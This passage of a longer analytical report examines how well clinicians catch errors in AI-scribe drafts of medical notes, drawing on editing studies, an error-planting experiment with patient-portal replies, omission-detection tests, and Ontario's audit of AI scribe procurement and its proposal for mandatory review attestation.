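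The 5.3% comes from only 356 drafts, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The volunteers were early adopters, who may have used the scribe more skilfully than their colleagues would. The raters also relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit. A doctor who has forgotten that she warned a patient about her eyesight won't report the missing warning as an omission, so the 18% is probably too low. But the doctors had been asked to look for errors, so they likely found more than they would have on an ordinary day.

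Other studies have found more errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, cites one study in which 70% of drafts contained at least one error, and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical elements. Some of the gap between 70% and UC Davis's 32% may come from different definitions of an error, since counting every mistake will give a higher figure than asking doctors what concerns them.

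### The vendor's measure of editing

The scribe's vendor supplied separate figures on how much the doctors changed the drafts. It counted the words that a doctor added, replaced or deleted, and divided the count by the number of words in the finished note. Because of technical problems, it could provide this figure for only 960 notes, nearly all of them from family practice and internal medicine. The median was 9.0%. The doctors signed 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) without changing anything. Physicians varied widely, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

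Taylor and colleagues describe the measure as the share of AI-generated words that doctors changed, but the formula also counts words that doctors added. If a doctor keeps all 200 words of a draft unchanged and adds 100 of her own, the formula gives 33% rather than 0%.

The measure also doesn't account for what the words mean. In a 300-word note for the woman with sore shoulders, correcting "fifty" milligrams of prednisolone to "fifteen" counts as a change of about 0.3%. Turning her history into a bulleted list might count as 40%, though it would make no difference to her treatment.

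Ear, nose and throat specialists at UC Davis rated 26 AI drafts and had no concerns about any of them. Yet in the 21 of their notes with editing data, the median share of words changed was 34.4%, about four times the figure for family practice. Only three of these specialists took part, and the rated notes may not be the ones with editing data. Still, they seem to have rewritten drafts mostly to suit their preferred style rather than to correct errors.

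### How many serious errors go through unedited

The software's drafts entered the record unchanged in 14.9% of notes, which could reflect either rubber-stamping or careful review. Raters had no concerns about 68% of drafts, and a careful doctor can properly sign one of those without editing it. The edit count would be the same if she had never read it.

Surprisingly few notes went unedited. If the two samples are comparable, doctors must have edited many drafts that had nothing wrong with them.

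The number of serious errors in unedited notes matters more for patients. The table applies the UC Davis rates to 1,000 drafts and assumes that doctors are as likely to edit a draft with a serious error as one without.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8 | 141 | 149 |
| Edited | 45 | 806 | 851 |
| Total | 53 | 947 | 1,000 |

On this assumption, out of every thousand drafts, doctors would sign about eight that contain a serious error, without making any edits. The assumption is untested because Taylor and colleagues did not link the ratings to the editing data. If doctors always fix serious errors, the true number is zero. It could also be well above eight, for example if rushed visits lead to both worse drafts and less editing.

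The 45 serious errors in the edited drafts may matter more than the eight in the unedited ones. A doctor can fix the spelling of a name and shorten the history but leave the wrong metformin instruction in place. If doctors who edited still missed one serious error in five, nine would remain in the edited notes. A hospital that inspected only its unedited notes would read 149 notes to find eight errors and miss the other nine.

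The same problem arises with individual doctors. The physician who changed 1.9% of the words may see simple cases, speak in a way that the scribe handles well, or not be reading the drafts. Taylor and colleagues suggest following the unedited rate over time as a sign of vigilance, which is a less demanding use of the measure than judging one doctor by it. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires knowing which errors were in the drafts, and the surest way to know is to plant them in an experiment.

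### What clinicians change, and why

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, compared drafts and final versions of notes for 200 encounters. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties who used two different scribes. Eight coders sorted the changes into 713 edits, each covering a sentence or a short run of sentences, and gave each edit one or more labels for what it concerned.

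Most of the edits concerned clinical content: 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Changes to terminology (11.6%) and to tone or certainty (7.2%) were much less common. One clinician changed a hospital admission in the patient's history to an emergency department visit. In the coders' example of a medication edit, the clinician replaced "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, with 500 milligrams.

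The study can't show that clinicians mostly edit to correct the AI, because nobody checked whether the draft or the final version was right. In one note, a clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood panel. The draft may have recorded the conversation accurately but been out of date by the time of signing. Guo and colleagues also sampled only notes that contained edits, so their results don't apply to the 14.9% that UC Davis doctors left unedited.

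*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of errors because it also used the transcripts. It followed 248 presentations at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne. Doctors added a median of 50 words to each note and, in the typical note, deleted nothing. The researchers used a language model to search the transcripts for the added content, and it found 722 of the 872 additions (83%). In most cases, then, the scribe had left out something that was said aloud. The company that makes the scribe supplied it for the study and is listed among the authors' affiliations, but a high rate of omissions reflects poorly on its product.

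This is good evidence that doctors repair omissions, but it can't show how many they missed. Listing what was in the transcript but not in the final note would give a better estimate, though doctors also leave things out on purpose.

Clinicians at UC Irvine mostly cut words from AI-drafted notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections and found 28% fewer everyday terms and 29% fewer medical terms in the final versions. Of the 207 clinicians it grouped by how much they changed, 175 were moderate editors and 28 changed so much that they had probably restructured whole drafts. The other four showed no change in the counted terms in any section. These four are the most likely to have approved drafts without checking them, but because the method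 counts only vocabulary, it can't distinguish a clinician who corrected only a number from one who never opened the draft.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the Irvine group (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them frequent users, about why they edit. Seventeen mentioned the accuracy of the record, but more mentioned other reasons: 26 wanted a more professional or shorter note, 25 wanted the detail their specialty expects, and 25 had billing, legal risk or the strength of the evidence in mind. These are counts of people rather than edits, so accuracy could still account for a large share of the changes.

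Some drafts contained alarming errors. One recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy order, which a nurse had come into the room about during the visit.

Other edits had little to do with error. A neurosurgeon described making sure the note recorded how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because insurers require it before they approve an operation. The content analysis would count that edit as clinical content, which helps explain how clinical content edits can dominate even though only 17 of 30 clinicians talked about accuracy.

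Clinicians also soften what the AI wrote. One interviewee had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, in case it turned up later. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) separately compared drafts with final notes and found that when clinicians replaced text, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Sometimes this corrects an error, as one interviewee complained that the scribe turned "possibly" into a definite statement. At other times the doctor is guarding against a lawsuit, and counting edits doesn't show which reason applies.

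Even edits that doctors consider clinically important may not improve care much. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports simulated consultations in which supervising physicians reviewed notes from human clinicians and from an AI that had interviewed the patient. The physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances and consistently corrected invented content. But an independent panel that compared edited with unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. A panel that grades whole plans might well miss the benefit of one corrected dose, so this result is more a reason to be cautious about counting edits than a reason to stop making them.

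### Why editing time is not reading time

Time might be a better guide to review than edits. Inova Health System in Virginia introduced an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) examines the 26,583 notes that clinicians produced with it between May 2024 and June 2025. Everyone who used the scribe also wrote notes without it, so the researchers could compare each clinician's AI and conventional notes. Among 164 clinicians, the median active editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI notes and 18.4 for conventional ones. The typical difference for one clinician was about ten seconds, well within the range of chance, even though clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI note.

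The way Inova measured time makes it hard to establish the hopeful interpretation that doctors typed less and spent the difference reading. The clock started when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft and stopped at the signature, leaving out any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. If a doctor read the whole draft for 50 seconds, then clicked on one wrong word, fixed it and signed, only the last few seconds would count. If she clicked first and then read for two minutes without touching the mouse, those two minutes could be left out. A doctor who kept moving the mouse while talking to a nurse would seem to be editing.

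The analysis also excluded notes that contained text but had zero seconds of editing time, because Kashiouris and colleagues considered that value implausible. It probably is implausible for a conventional note, but the log may record zero seconds for an AI draft when a doctor signs it without clicking in the text. The exclusion could therefore have removed the notes that would reveal rubber-stamping. The study did not assess whether the notes were accurate.

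Akhlaghi and colleagues included reading time in their Melbourne figures, but they calculated it instead of measuring it. They assumed that doctors read every draft in full at 238 words a minute, or about 45 seconds a note. With that assumption, they estimated that the scribe saved 7.1 hours of documentation time over the study. The estimate would not reflect the extra time saved by a doctor who skipped the reading.

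The time between draft and signature would also be useful to know, because the doctor's memory of the visit fades. Hospital record systems log both times, but published studies tend to report related measures instead. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, for example, found that clinicians spent 57 fewer seconds in the record system per encounter when they used a scribe, while documentation after the shift rose by nine seconds. Neither figure separates reading from typing or shows how long a draft waited.

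At Inova, after the full rollout, clinicians finished AI notes an average of 21.3 hours after deciding to admit or discharge the patient, compared with 24.9 hours for conventional notes. A few very late notes may account for much of that average. But a scribe usually produces its draft within minutes, so some drafts must have waited until the next day or later. Those doctors would have had a less fresh memory of the visit than the UC Davis raters, who typically judged their drafts the same day.

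### Editing as users gain experience

In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) studied physicians in a large academic health network that used Abridge's scribe. The physicians accepted roughly 80% to 90% of the AI's text without modification throughout, and the share rose with experience. They were also about 12 percentage points more likely to keep the AI's note at all after six to twelve months than in their first month.

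Across the sample, physicians kept the AI-generated note in only 29% of sessions. A doctor who finds a draft unusable can discard it and write her own, but the unedited rate leaves out this kind of correction because it is based only on edits to signed notes.

Aslim and colleagues interpret the rising acceptance as a sign that physicians learn to run visits in ways that help the scribe produce better drafts. The Irvine interviews support this interpretation. Clinicians described saying aloud where a rash was when the patient only pointed, naming examination findings as they went, and summarising the plan at the end of the visit. These habits should reduce omissions, and therefore the need for edits.

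Automation bias would produce the same trend, though, if a run of good drafts led doctors to read less closely. Software updates could also have improved the drafts without any change in the doctors. To separate these explanations, someone other than the doctor would have to check drafts from a physician's first and twelfth months against the recordings. Errors falling as fast as edits would support the learning explanation, but if only edits fell, the doctors had stopped catching errors.

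As the physicians in Aslim and colleagues' study spent less time writing notes, each took on five or six more visits a month, so not all of the time saved was available for review.

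## Whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, tested whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts. Biro and colleagues, from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, gave physicians AI-drafted replies with known errors to send to patients, then looked at what they sent. This method can show which errors a doctor missed, while counting edits can't. Replies to patients' messages differ from visit notes in important ways, but nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on clinicians reviewing notes of their own visits.

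### Four wrong replies out of eighteen

Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 fictitious messages. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

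Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the study classed the errors as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. The errors in the drug name and the vaccine advice fit the description of inaccuracies, and the two missed emergencies fit that of omissions.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI-generated replies that contained errors. The average physician missed two thirds of the wrong replies, and only one physician fixed all four. For each wrong reply, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix the error, and 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the reply unedited.

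The 20 physicians each had four wrong replies, which made 80 chances to catch an error. By these percentages, they fixed about 27, sent about 32 untouched, and edited the remaining 21 or so without removing the error. When a physician edited a wrong reply, the error survived more than two times in five. The earlier illustration for UC Davis assumed that doctors who edited a note would miss one serious error in five, which left nine in every thousand drafts. At the rate in this experiment, about 20 would remain. The experiment used messages rather than notes, so this is only a rough guide, but one in five now looks optimistic.

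In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. But at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe had sent a patient an uncorrected error during the task. A hospital will therefore learn very little about the drafts' safety by asking its doctors.

The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The experiment was small, with twenty physicians and four errors. It had no comparison group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many doctors would have overlooked the ketoacidosis without AI. The patients were also invented, and physicians may read more carefully when a real child is ill.

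Other features of the experiment probably made the errors easier to catch than they would be in a clinic. More than a fifth of the replies were wrong, whereas Taylor and colleagues found serious errors in about 5% of the drafts that UC Davis doctors rated. Biro and colleagues suspect that physicians become less vigilant after a run of good drafts. If they are right, physicians who see an error once a day would catch a smaller share of errors than physicians who see four in one sitting.

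*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT for discharge summaries and referral letters. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check its output less. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who rarely check will also find few errors and so have little reason to lose trust. Respondents said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, but this may be too high because people tend to overestimate their own diligence.

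### What the author of a note knows

A physician answering a portal message can check the AI draft against the patient's words on the screen. The message about the sick child described the symptoms, so the physician only had to recognise what they meant. A doctor signing a visit note may have no written record of what the patient said, but she can compare the draft with what she remembers of the visit.

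The missed ketoacidosis is therefore the error least relevant to visit notes. A doctor who has examined a child with ketoacidosis doesn't depend on the draft to identify it. If she misses the diagnosis, she misses it during the visit, and the scribe will record her mistake. The misspelled drug name poses almost the same problem in notes, because a tired doctor can skim past it in either document. Out-of-date vaccine advice becomes a problem in notes only if the scribe suggests parts of the plan.

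Having been present at the consultation should help clinicians most with catching invented content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. The researchers work at a company that evaluates AI systems, though they did not sell any of the scribes. Two of the three products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not, and the note still included an examination section describing the rash.

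Anyone who remembers that the visit was a phone call can reject that section immediately, provided she reads it. In the same audit, two of the products recorded a treatment as given when the clinician had proposed it and then decided against it. That error would be harder to catch, because a doctor reviewing the note that evening might remember proposing the treatment but forget deciding against it.

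A doctor's memory of a visit won't help her catch an error in the draft if she heard the same error during the visit. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers scripted five visits between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, had the interpreter make 20 deliberate mistakes, and checked which ones appeared in the notes of two scribes. No clinician reviewed those notes. But if a patient reports two weeks of chest pain and the interpreter says two days, a doctor who speaks no Spanish will remember two days, and a draft with the same mistake will look correct to her.

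### Catching inventions and catching omissions

A few studies have measured how well clinicians find errors in AI-written medical text when they can compare it with the source. *CARE* (2026), by Bedi and colleagues, describes software that flags suspected omissions and hallucinations in medical summaries. Three clinicians reviewed documents with and without the flags. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the scribe audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues report that clinicians in the *CARE* study found 50.4% of the omissions with the source document alongside. They call this an optimistic upper bound.

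When software flagged suspect sentences, the clinicians in Bedi's study removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences and left 44% in the text. The percentages for hallucinations and omissions come from different conditions, so they don't show which type of error is harder to find.

With the flags on, the share of omissions counted as found was much higher, at 79%. The software flagged 56.7% and the clinicians found a further 22.3%. That total includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician paid attention to the flag. Bedi and colleagues did not record which flags the clinicians accepted, and no clinician scored the edited summaries. With only three reviewers, they describe the findings as preliminary.

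Reviewers also vary a great deal in how many errors they catch. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in text. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. A missing word is a fairly easy omission to notice because the sentence around it often stops making sense.

Fox and colleagues also use the portal-message experiment to argue that people, unlike AI checkers, miss omissions no more often than other errors. The physicians caught both kinds at similar rates, between a quarter and about a third. This comparison is weak evidence because the experiment included only two wrong replies of each kind. Five of the 20 physicians noticed the ketoacidosis, which is compatible with a true catch rate from about 11% to 47%.

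The omissions in that experiment were also unusual because the patient's own message, on the same screen, showed that the urgent advice the AI had left out was needed. Nothing on the screen points to the missing warning in the note for the woman with sore shoulders. O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. That is probably right for visit notes, but nobody has yet measured how much harder omissions are for the doctor who held the visit to catch.

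### Why an omission is hard to see

A doctor can question the invented line "denies jaw pain" because she can see it in the draft. To notice a missing warning, she first has to work out what the note should contain.

Omissions in a draft don't look suspicious, because all notes leave things out. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) cites a study of home care in which nurses never documented about half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. Some of those omissions were reasonable, for instance when a problem was not severe enough to record. A doctor reviewing a draft has to distinguish reasonable omissions from dangerous ones, which look the same in the note.

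While building a test, Fox and colleagues used AI auditors to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the visit transcripts. They found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and missing facts were the most common kind in the larger collection. They had to repair the notes before they could remove one fact from each and be sure what was missing. Even then, 44% of their attempts to completely remove a fact failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

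The researchers used the finished test on AI judges, which are language models that read a transcript and a note and look for errors. Each judge rated a complete note and a copy with one error, and its result was the fraction of times it rated the flawed copy lower. Random guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Telling the judge to look for missing information, asking for a score instead of a yes or no, and asking eight times all helped a little.

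Changing the task improved detection more. The software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note, so it answered questions like "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" instead of "is anything missing?" Both versions of this method still missed most of the omissions. One flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes, and the other flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

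Language models don't read as people do, so these scores aren't direct evidence about doctors. But people do seem to find narrow questions easy to answer. A physician on the research team judged whether each of ten notes, on which two of the AI methods disagreed, captured one named fact. The physician could answer "unsure" but never did, and agreed with the fact-by-fact method all ten times. Before opening a draft, a doctor could similarly list three or four points it must include, though nobody has tested whether this helps.

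The fact-by-fact method can also miss an omission when the fact is repeated elsewhere in the note, as about a third of the facts in the test notes were. When the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere, the method caught none of the 33 cases in one set of notes. In one example, the doctor's conclusion still cited an examination finding that was missing from the examination section. The harm may be smaller because the fact is still in the note, but a colleague who reads only the examination section will not see it.

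The fact-by-fact method flagged 51.7% of the three commercial scribes' notes that had a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the earlier audit had found nothing wrong. Some of the notes in the latter group probably had gaps that the audit missed. Even so, a doctor who gets warnings on about one in five apparently sound notes may start to dismiss the warnings.

Seeing the AI's reasoning can also change a reviewer's judgement in ways that are hard to interpret. The same physician graded the importance of 24 facts in under eight minutes and disagreed with the AI on 15. After seeing its grades and reasons, the physician raised five of the 15 to "critical". One was a cough that mattered because the patient also had signs of a clot in the leg. The exercise can't establish whether the physician missed the context in the quick first pass or was simply persuaded by the AI.

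### What review did for dictated notes

The most encouraging figure for review predates generative drafting. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined 217 notes that doctors at two US health systems dictated in 2016.

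A professional transcriptionist corrected each note before the doctor reviewed it. The software's text had 7.4 errors per 100 words, which fell to 0.4 after the transcriptionist's corrections and 0.3 in the signed notes. The transcriptionist therefore removed nearly all of the errors, and the doctor's review removed perhaps a quarter of the few that remained.

This is still good evidence that review can work, but under conditions that most users of AI scribes don't have. Transcriptionists could listen to the dictation while they read, and correcting text was their whole job. The doctor had chosen every word of the note, so the typical error was a misheard word. An ambient scribe selects what to include in the note, and comparing text with audio word by word isn't enough to check that selection.

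Errors in dictated notes could still seriously harm patients. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which speech recognition turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow" and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In another case, an error about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site.

### The London patient who did not have diabetes

In July 2025, Fortune reported that a London man without diabetes had been invited to a screening appointment for people with the disease. His family doctor's practice used software from Anima Health to summarise medical documents. An AI-generated summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes and suspected heart disease, and included the address of a hospital that does not exist.

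An NHS representative told Fortune that a medical summariser, a staff member who condenses documents for patients' records, had spotted the mistake in the summary and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The representative called it a one-off case of human error.

On that account, the reviewer noticed that the AI was wrong, which was the difficult part, but the error got through at the last and simplest step. None of the detection rates above would measure that kind of failure. Rechecking the saved version would have caught the error, and so would software that showed the summariser the changes before saving them.

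The patient discovered the error because the false diabetes diagnosis led to a letter being sent to him. If the summary had instead omitted a real diabetes diagnosis, there might have been no letter to alert him.

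## Ontario's audit of AI scribes and the proposal for mandatory attestation

Ontario depends on its doctors to notice AI errors and save the corrections, much as the London practice depended on one member of staff. In May 2026 the province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed the notes.

The recommendation appears in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Part of that audit examined how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, chose 20 approved vendors of AI scribes. Clinicians can buy from these vendors but don't have to.

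### Two recorded visits and twenty systems

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a clinician talking to a patient. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. They found at least one kind of inaccuracy in the notes from each of the 20 vendors later approved.

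Nine of the systems made things up. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. That line could falsely reassure a later doctor, as could the invented "denies jaw pain".

Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and six of those missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes had such gaps. The auditor's summary chart includes only the six, which makes omissions look like the rarest problem when they were the most common. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a think tank's account of a meeting where Spence presented the audit, repeats the chart's figure of 30%.

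Two recordings aren't enough to establish an error rate for ordinary visits. Because every system processed the same audio, one drug name that was hard to make out could account for most of the twelve wrong drugs. Unlike the UC Davis doctors, the auditor also doesn't grade the errors by severity.

The test may have made the products look better than they are, though. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Supply Ontario didn't ask for a live demonstration, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result.

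### How little accuracy counted

Supply Ontario scored the bids out of 530 points and allotted 20 of them, just under 4%, to the accuracy of the notes. A vendor's presence in Ontario, including its local partnerships and the location of its headquarters, was worth 159 points, and the criterion covering the interface, training and price was worth 28.

A bidder needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any one criterion at this stage. The approved vendors averaged 405 points overall and 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A vendor with those average scores would still have won approval with a zero for accuracy.

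The auditor advised Supply Ontario to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future. The agency disagreed, saying the existing weight was appropriate given the mandatory requirements. This defence is weak because bidders met the first-stage requirements by attesting that they complied. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who research health technology, argue in *If AI scribes were the test run*, published in Healthy Debate, that this reliance on vendors' word matters more than the hallucinations. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no independent security report or certificate, though all of them declared that they kept the necessary documents.

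### The recommendation and the reply

OntarioMD, one of the two organisations that supplied evaluators, had issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes manually. The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors "were not required to attest" to this review through a sign-off feature in the scribe. The finding concerns what the province required, and some products may have had such a feature anyway.

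She recommended that Supply Ontario make vendors "implement IT controls within their AI Scribe systems to enforce an attestation from users", confirming "their review of notes produced". Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to explore with vendors whether it would be feasible to make "confirmation of notes review" mandatory the next time it buys scribes. That leaves the 20 approved systems as they are. The agency went further on security, saying that all its current scribe contracts already require annual independent reports.

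The recommendation doesn't specify what the doctor must check the note against or when she must attest. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, she should attest before the note becomes final in the patient's record. The timing matters because some offices, for privacy, keep the scribe separate from their record system and paste the notes across. A doctor there could attest inside the scribe, then paste the note into the wrong patient's file or introduce a mistake while editing it.

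The rule also would not cover every scribe. One Ontario family doctor built his own, which runs on his laptop and a local server. He also uses ChatGPT to write notes from transcripts after removing identifying details. The conditions in Supply Ontario's contracts apply to neither tool.

By June the government had said it had acted on some of the audit's recommendations, but Supply Ontario does not appear to have announced anything more about attestation. The auditor's office checks progress after two years and again after five, so the first formal check is due in 2028.

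Use of the software has grown in the meantime. A national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, which offered funded licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, has supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters. Its organisers did watch vendors demonstrate their products live. In December, *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) called on patients to refuse the technology.

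### Old systems and assumed review

Several doctors thought the audit was unfair. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, pointed out in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026) that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. Will Falk, a consultant, made a similar complaint in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

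The auditor gives no date for the test, but it must have come before April 2025, when the list of approved vendors took effect. The C.D. Howe Institute applies the findings to tools in use through summer 2025. Both dates could be right, since doctors may have kept using products that Supply Ontario had tested the year before, with any updates the vendors had made.

The test's age is a good reason not to quote "12 of 20" as today's error rate, but a weaker reason to reject attestation. Neither critic cites a repeat of the test on newer versions, and in the 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, two of three commercial scribes still invented physical examinations for telephone calls. Better software would also make errors rarer, which would probably make doctors less alert to them.

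Critics also complain that the audit reported errors in unreviewed drafts and left out the doctors who correct them. Falk said every serious deployment assumes clinician review. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reported that he also stressed that the errors arose in testing rather than in use with doctors.

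Crawford is right that the test doesn't show a wrong drug reaching any real patient's record. But the auditor did address review. She described the guidelines and noted that the province had not required doctors to confirm that they followed them. To reply that doctors will always review is to assume what is in dispute. When Biro and colleagues gave physicians only the task of checking AI-drafted messages, the average physician missed two thirds of the wrong ones.

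Officials also said they had received no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians using scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is only mildly reassuring, because a patient whose note leaves out her depression is unlikely to trace poor care a year later to the scribe.

Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Glauser that doctors must add to and cut from an AI draft as they would with a medical student's notes. The comparison is sensible, but it partly supports the auditor, because Medicare does not accept a trainee's scan report that a doctor has only countersigned.

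Doctors do catch errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, corrected a note that gave a patient's country as Iraq instead of Iran, and another that listed a patient who had two drinks a week as a non-drinker. He had noticed no errors in how the scribe summarised visits. There may have been none, but a missing detail would have been harder to notice than the wrong words he caught.

### Whether a required click makes doctors read

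The auditor offers no evidence that doctors read drafts more carefully when software makes them attest. The effect probably depends on the doctor. Clicking to attest adds nothing to the check if she already reads every draft, and she can still click if she never reads them. Software that records only the click produces the same record in both cases.

Mandatory attestation is most likely to help with doctors who usually read the AI drafts but are tempted to skip the last few of the day. Some of them will read the note rather than falsely attest that they did.

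A click could also help when someone interrupts a review. A confirmation box might have reminded the distracted NHS summariser in London that the correction was unfinished.

Even if attestation led every doctor to read the AI's draft, many errors would remain. The physicians in Biro's experiment often edited a wrong reply without removing the error, and they could have honestly attested to reviewing those replies. Attestation would have been more likely to help with the wrong replies they sent unedited, though they had probably read some of those too.

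Doctors already have to confirm many things in electronic records. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, for instance, prescribing software typically shows a warning and makes her confirm the order. Doctors commonly dismiss such warnings, often because the interaction doesn't matter for that patient, and a long run of irrelevant warnings makes it easy to dismiss an important one. A request to attest would give a doctor even less reason to stop and think, because it would look the same on a perfect note as on one with the wrong drug, whereas a drug warning is specific to the order in front of her. Medicare's statement of review is a closer precedent, and supervisors can insert it with a saved command.

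One argument for requiring an attestation click is that it takes almost no time. Infoway's programme averages about 1.2 million encounters a month, or roughly 120 for each of 10,000 clinicians. If an attestation takes two seconds, each clinician would spend four minutes a month on them. But reading 120 notes would take about an hour and a half, at the 45 seconds a note that Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed. If Ontario introduced the attestation and found that doctors spent only four extra minutes a month, it would have good reason to doubt that they were reading more.

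### What the click records

Doctors are already responsible for their notes, and Li told Glauser that Canada's regulators and licensing bodies are clear on this. The attestation would add a claim that a licensing body could test if it had other evidence, such as an access log.

Without such evidence, the record mainly affects who takes the blame. Suppose an AI scribe writes the wrong drug, the doctor misses it and a patient is harmed. The vendor can point to her statement that she reviewed the note. She may have read it carefully and missed the error, as most people would, but the statement makes her look careless or dishonest. If vendors can rely on attestations like this, they will have less pressure to fix the software.

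The auditor recommended an attestation for doctors without asking for any evidence to back it up, though elsewhere in the audit she was sceptical of attestations from vendors. When vendors declared that they held security documents, she recommended that Supply Ontario obtain independent reports. She was also not satisfied with their signed statements that the test notes were unedited, and recommended live demonstrations.

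Treating doctors differently from vendors has some justification. Doctors have professional duties to their patients and can lose their licences for dishonesty, whereas a vendor is trying to win a contract. But an honest doctor can believe she has reviewed a note that she only skimmed, and her professional duties won't correct that belief.

### How the click becomes automatic

A doctor who sees twenty patients a day would attest more than 4,000 times a year. About one draft in 19 would contain a serious error, at the rate UC Davis doctors reported. She could click without reading the other 18 and no serious harm would follow. She might not learn about the error in the nineteenth for months, if at all, so she would come to believe from experience that clicking without reading is safe.

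Clinics could make the habit worse. A manager who sees unsigned notes piling up may ask the vendor for a button that attests to all of them at once. Each attestation would then look the same in the record as one made after a careful reading.

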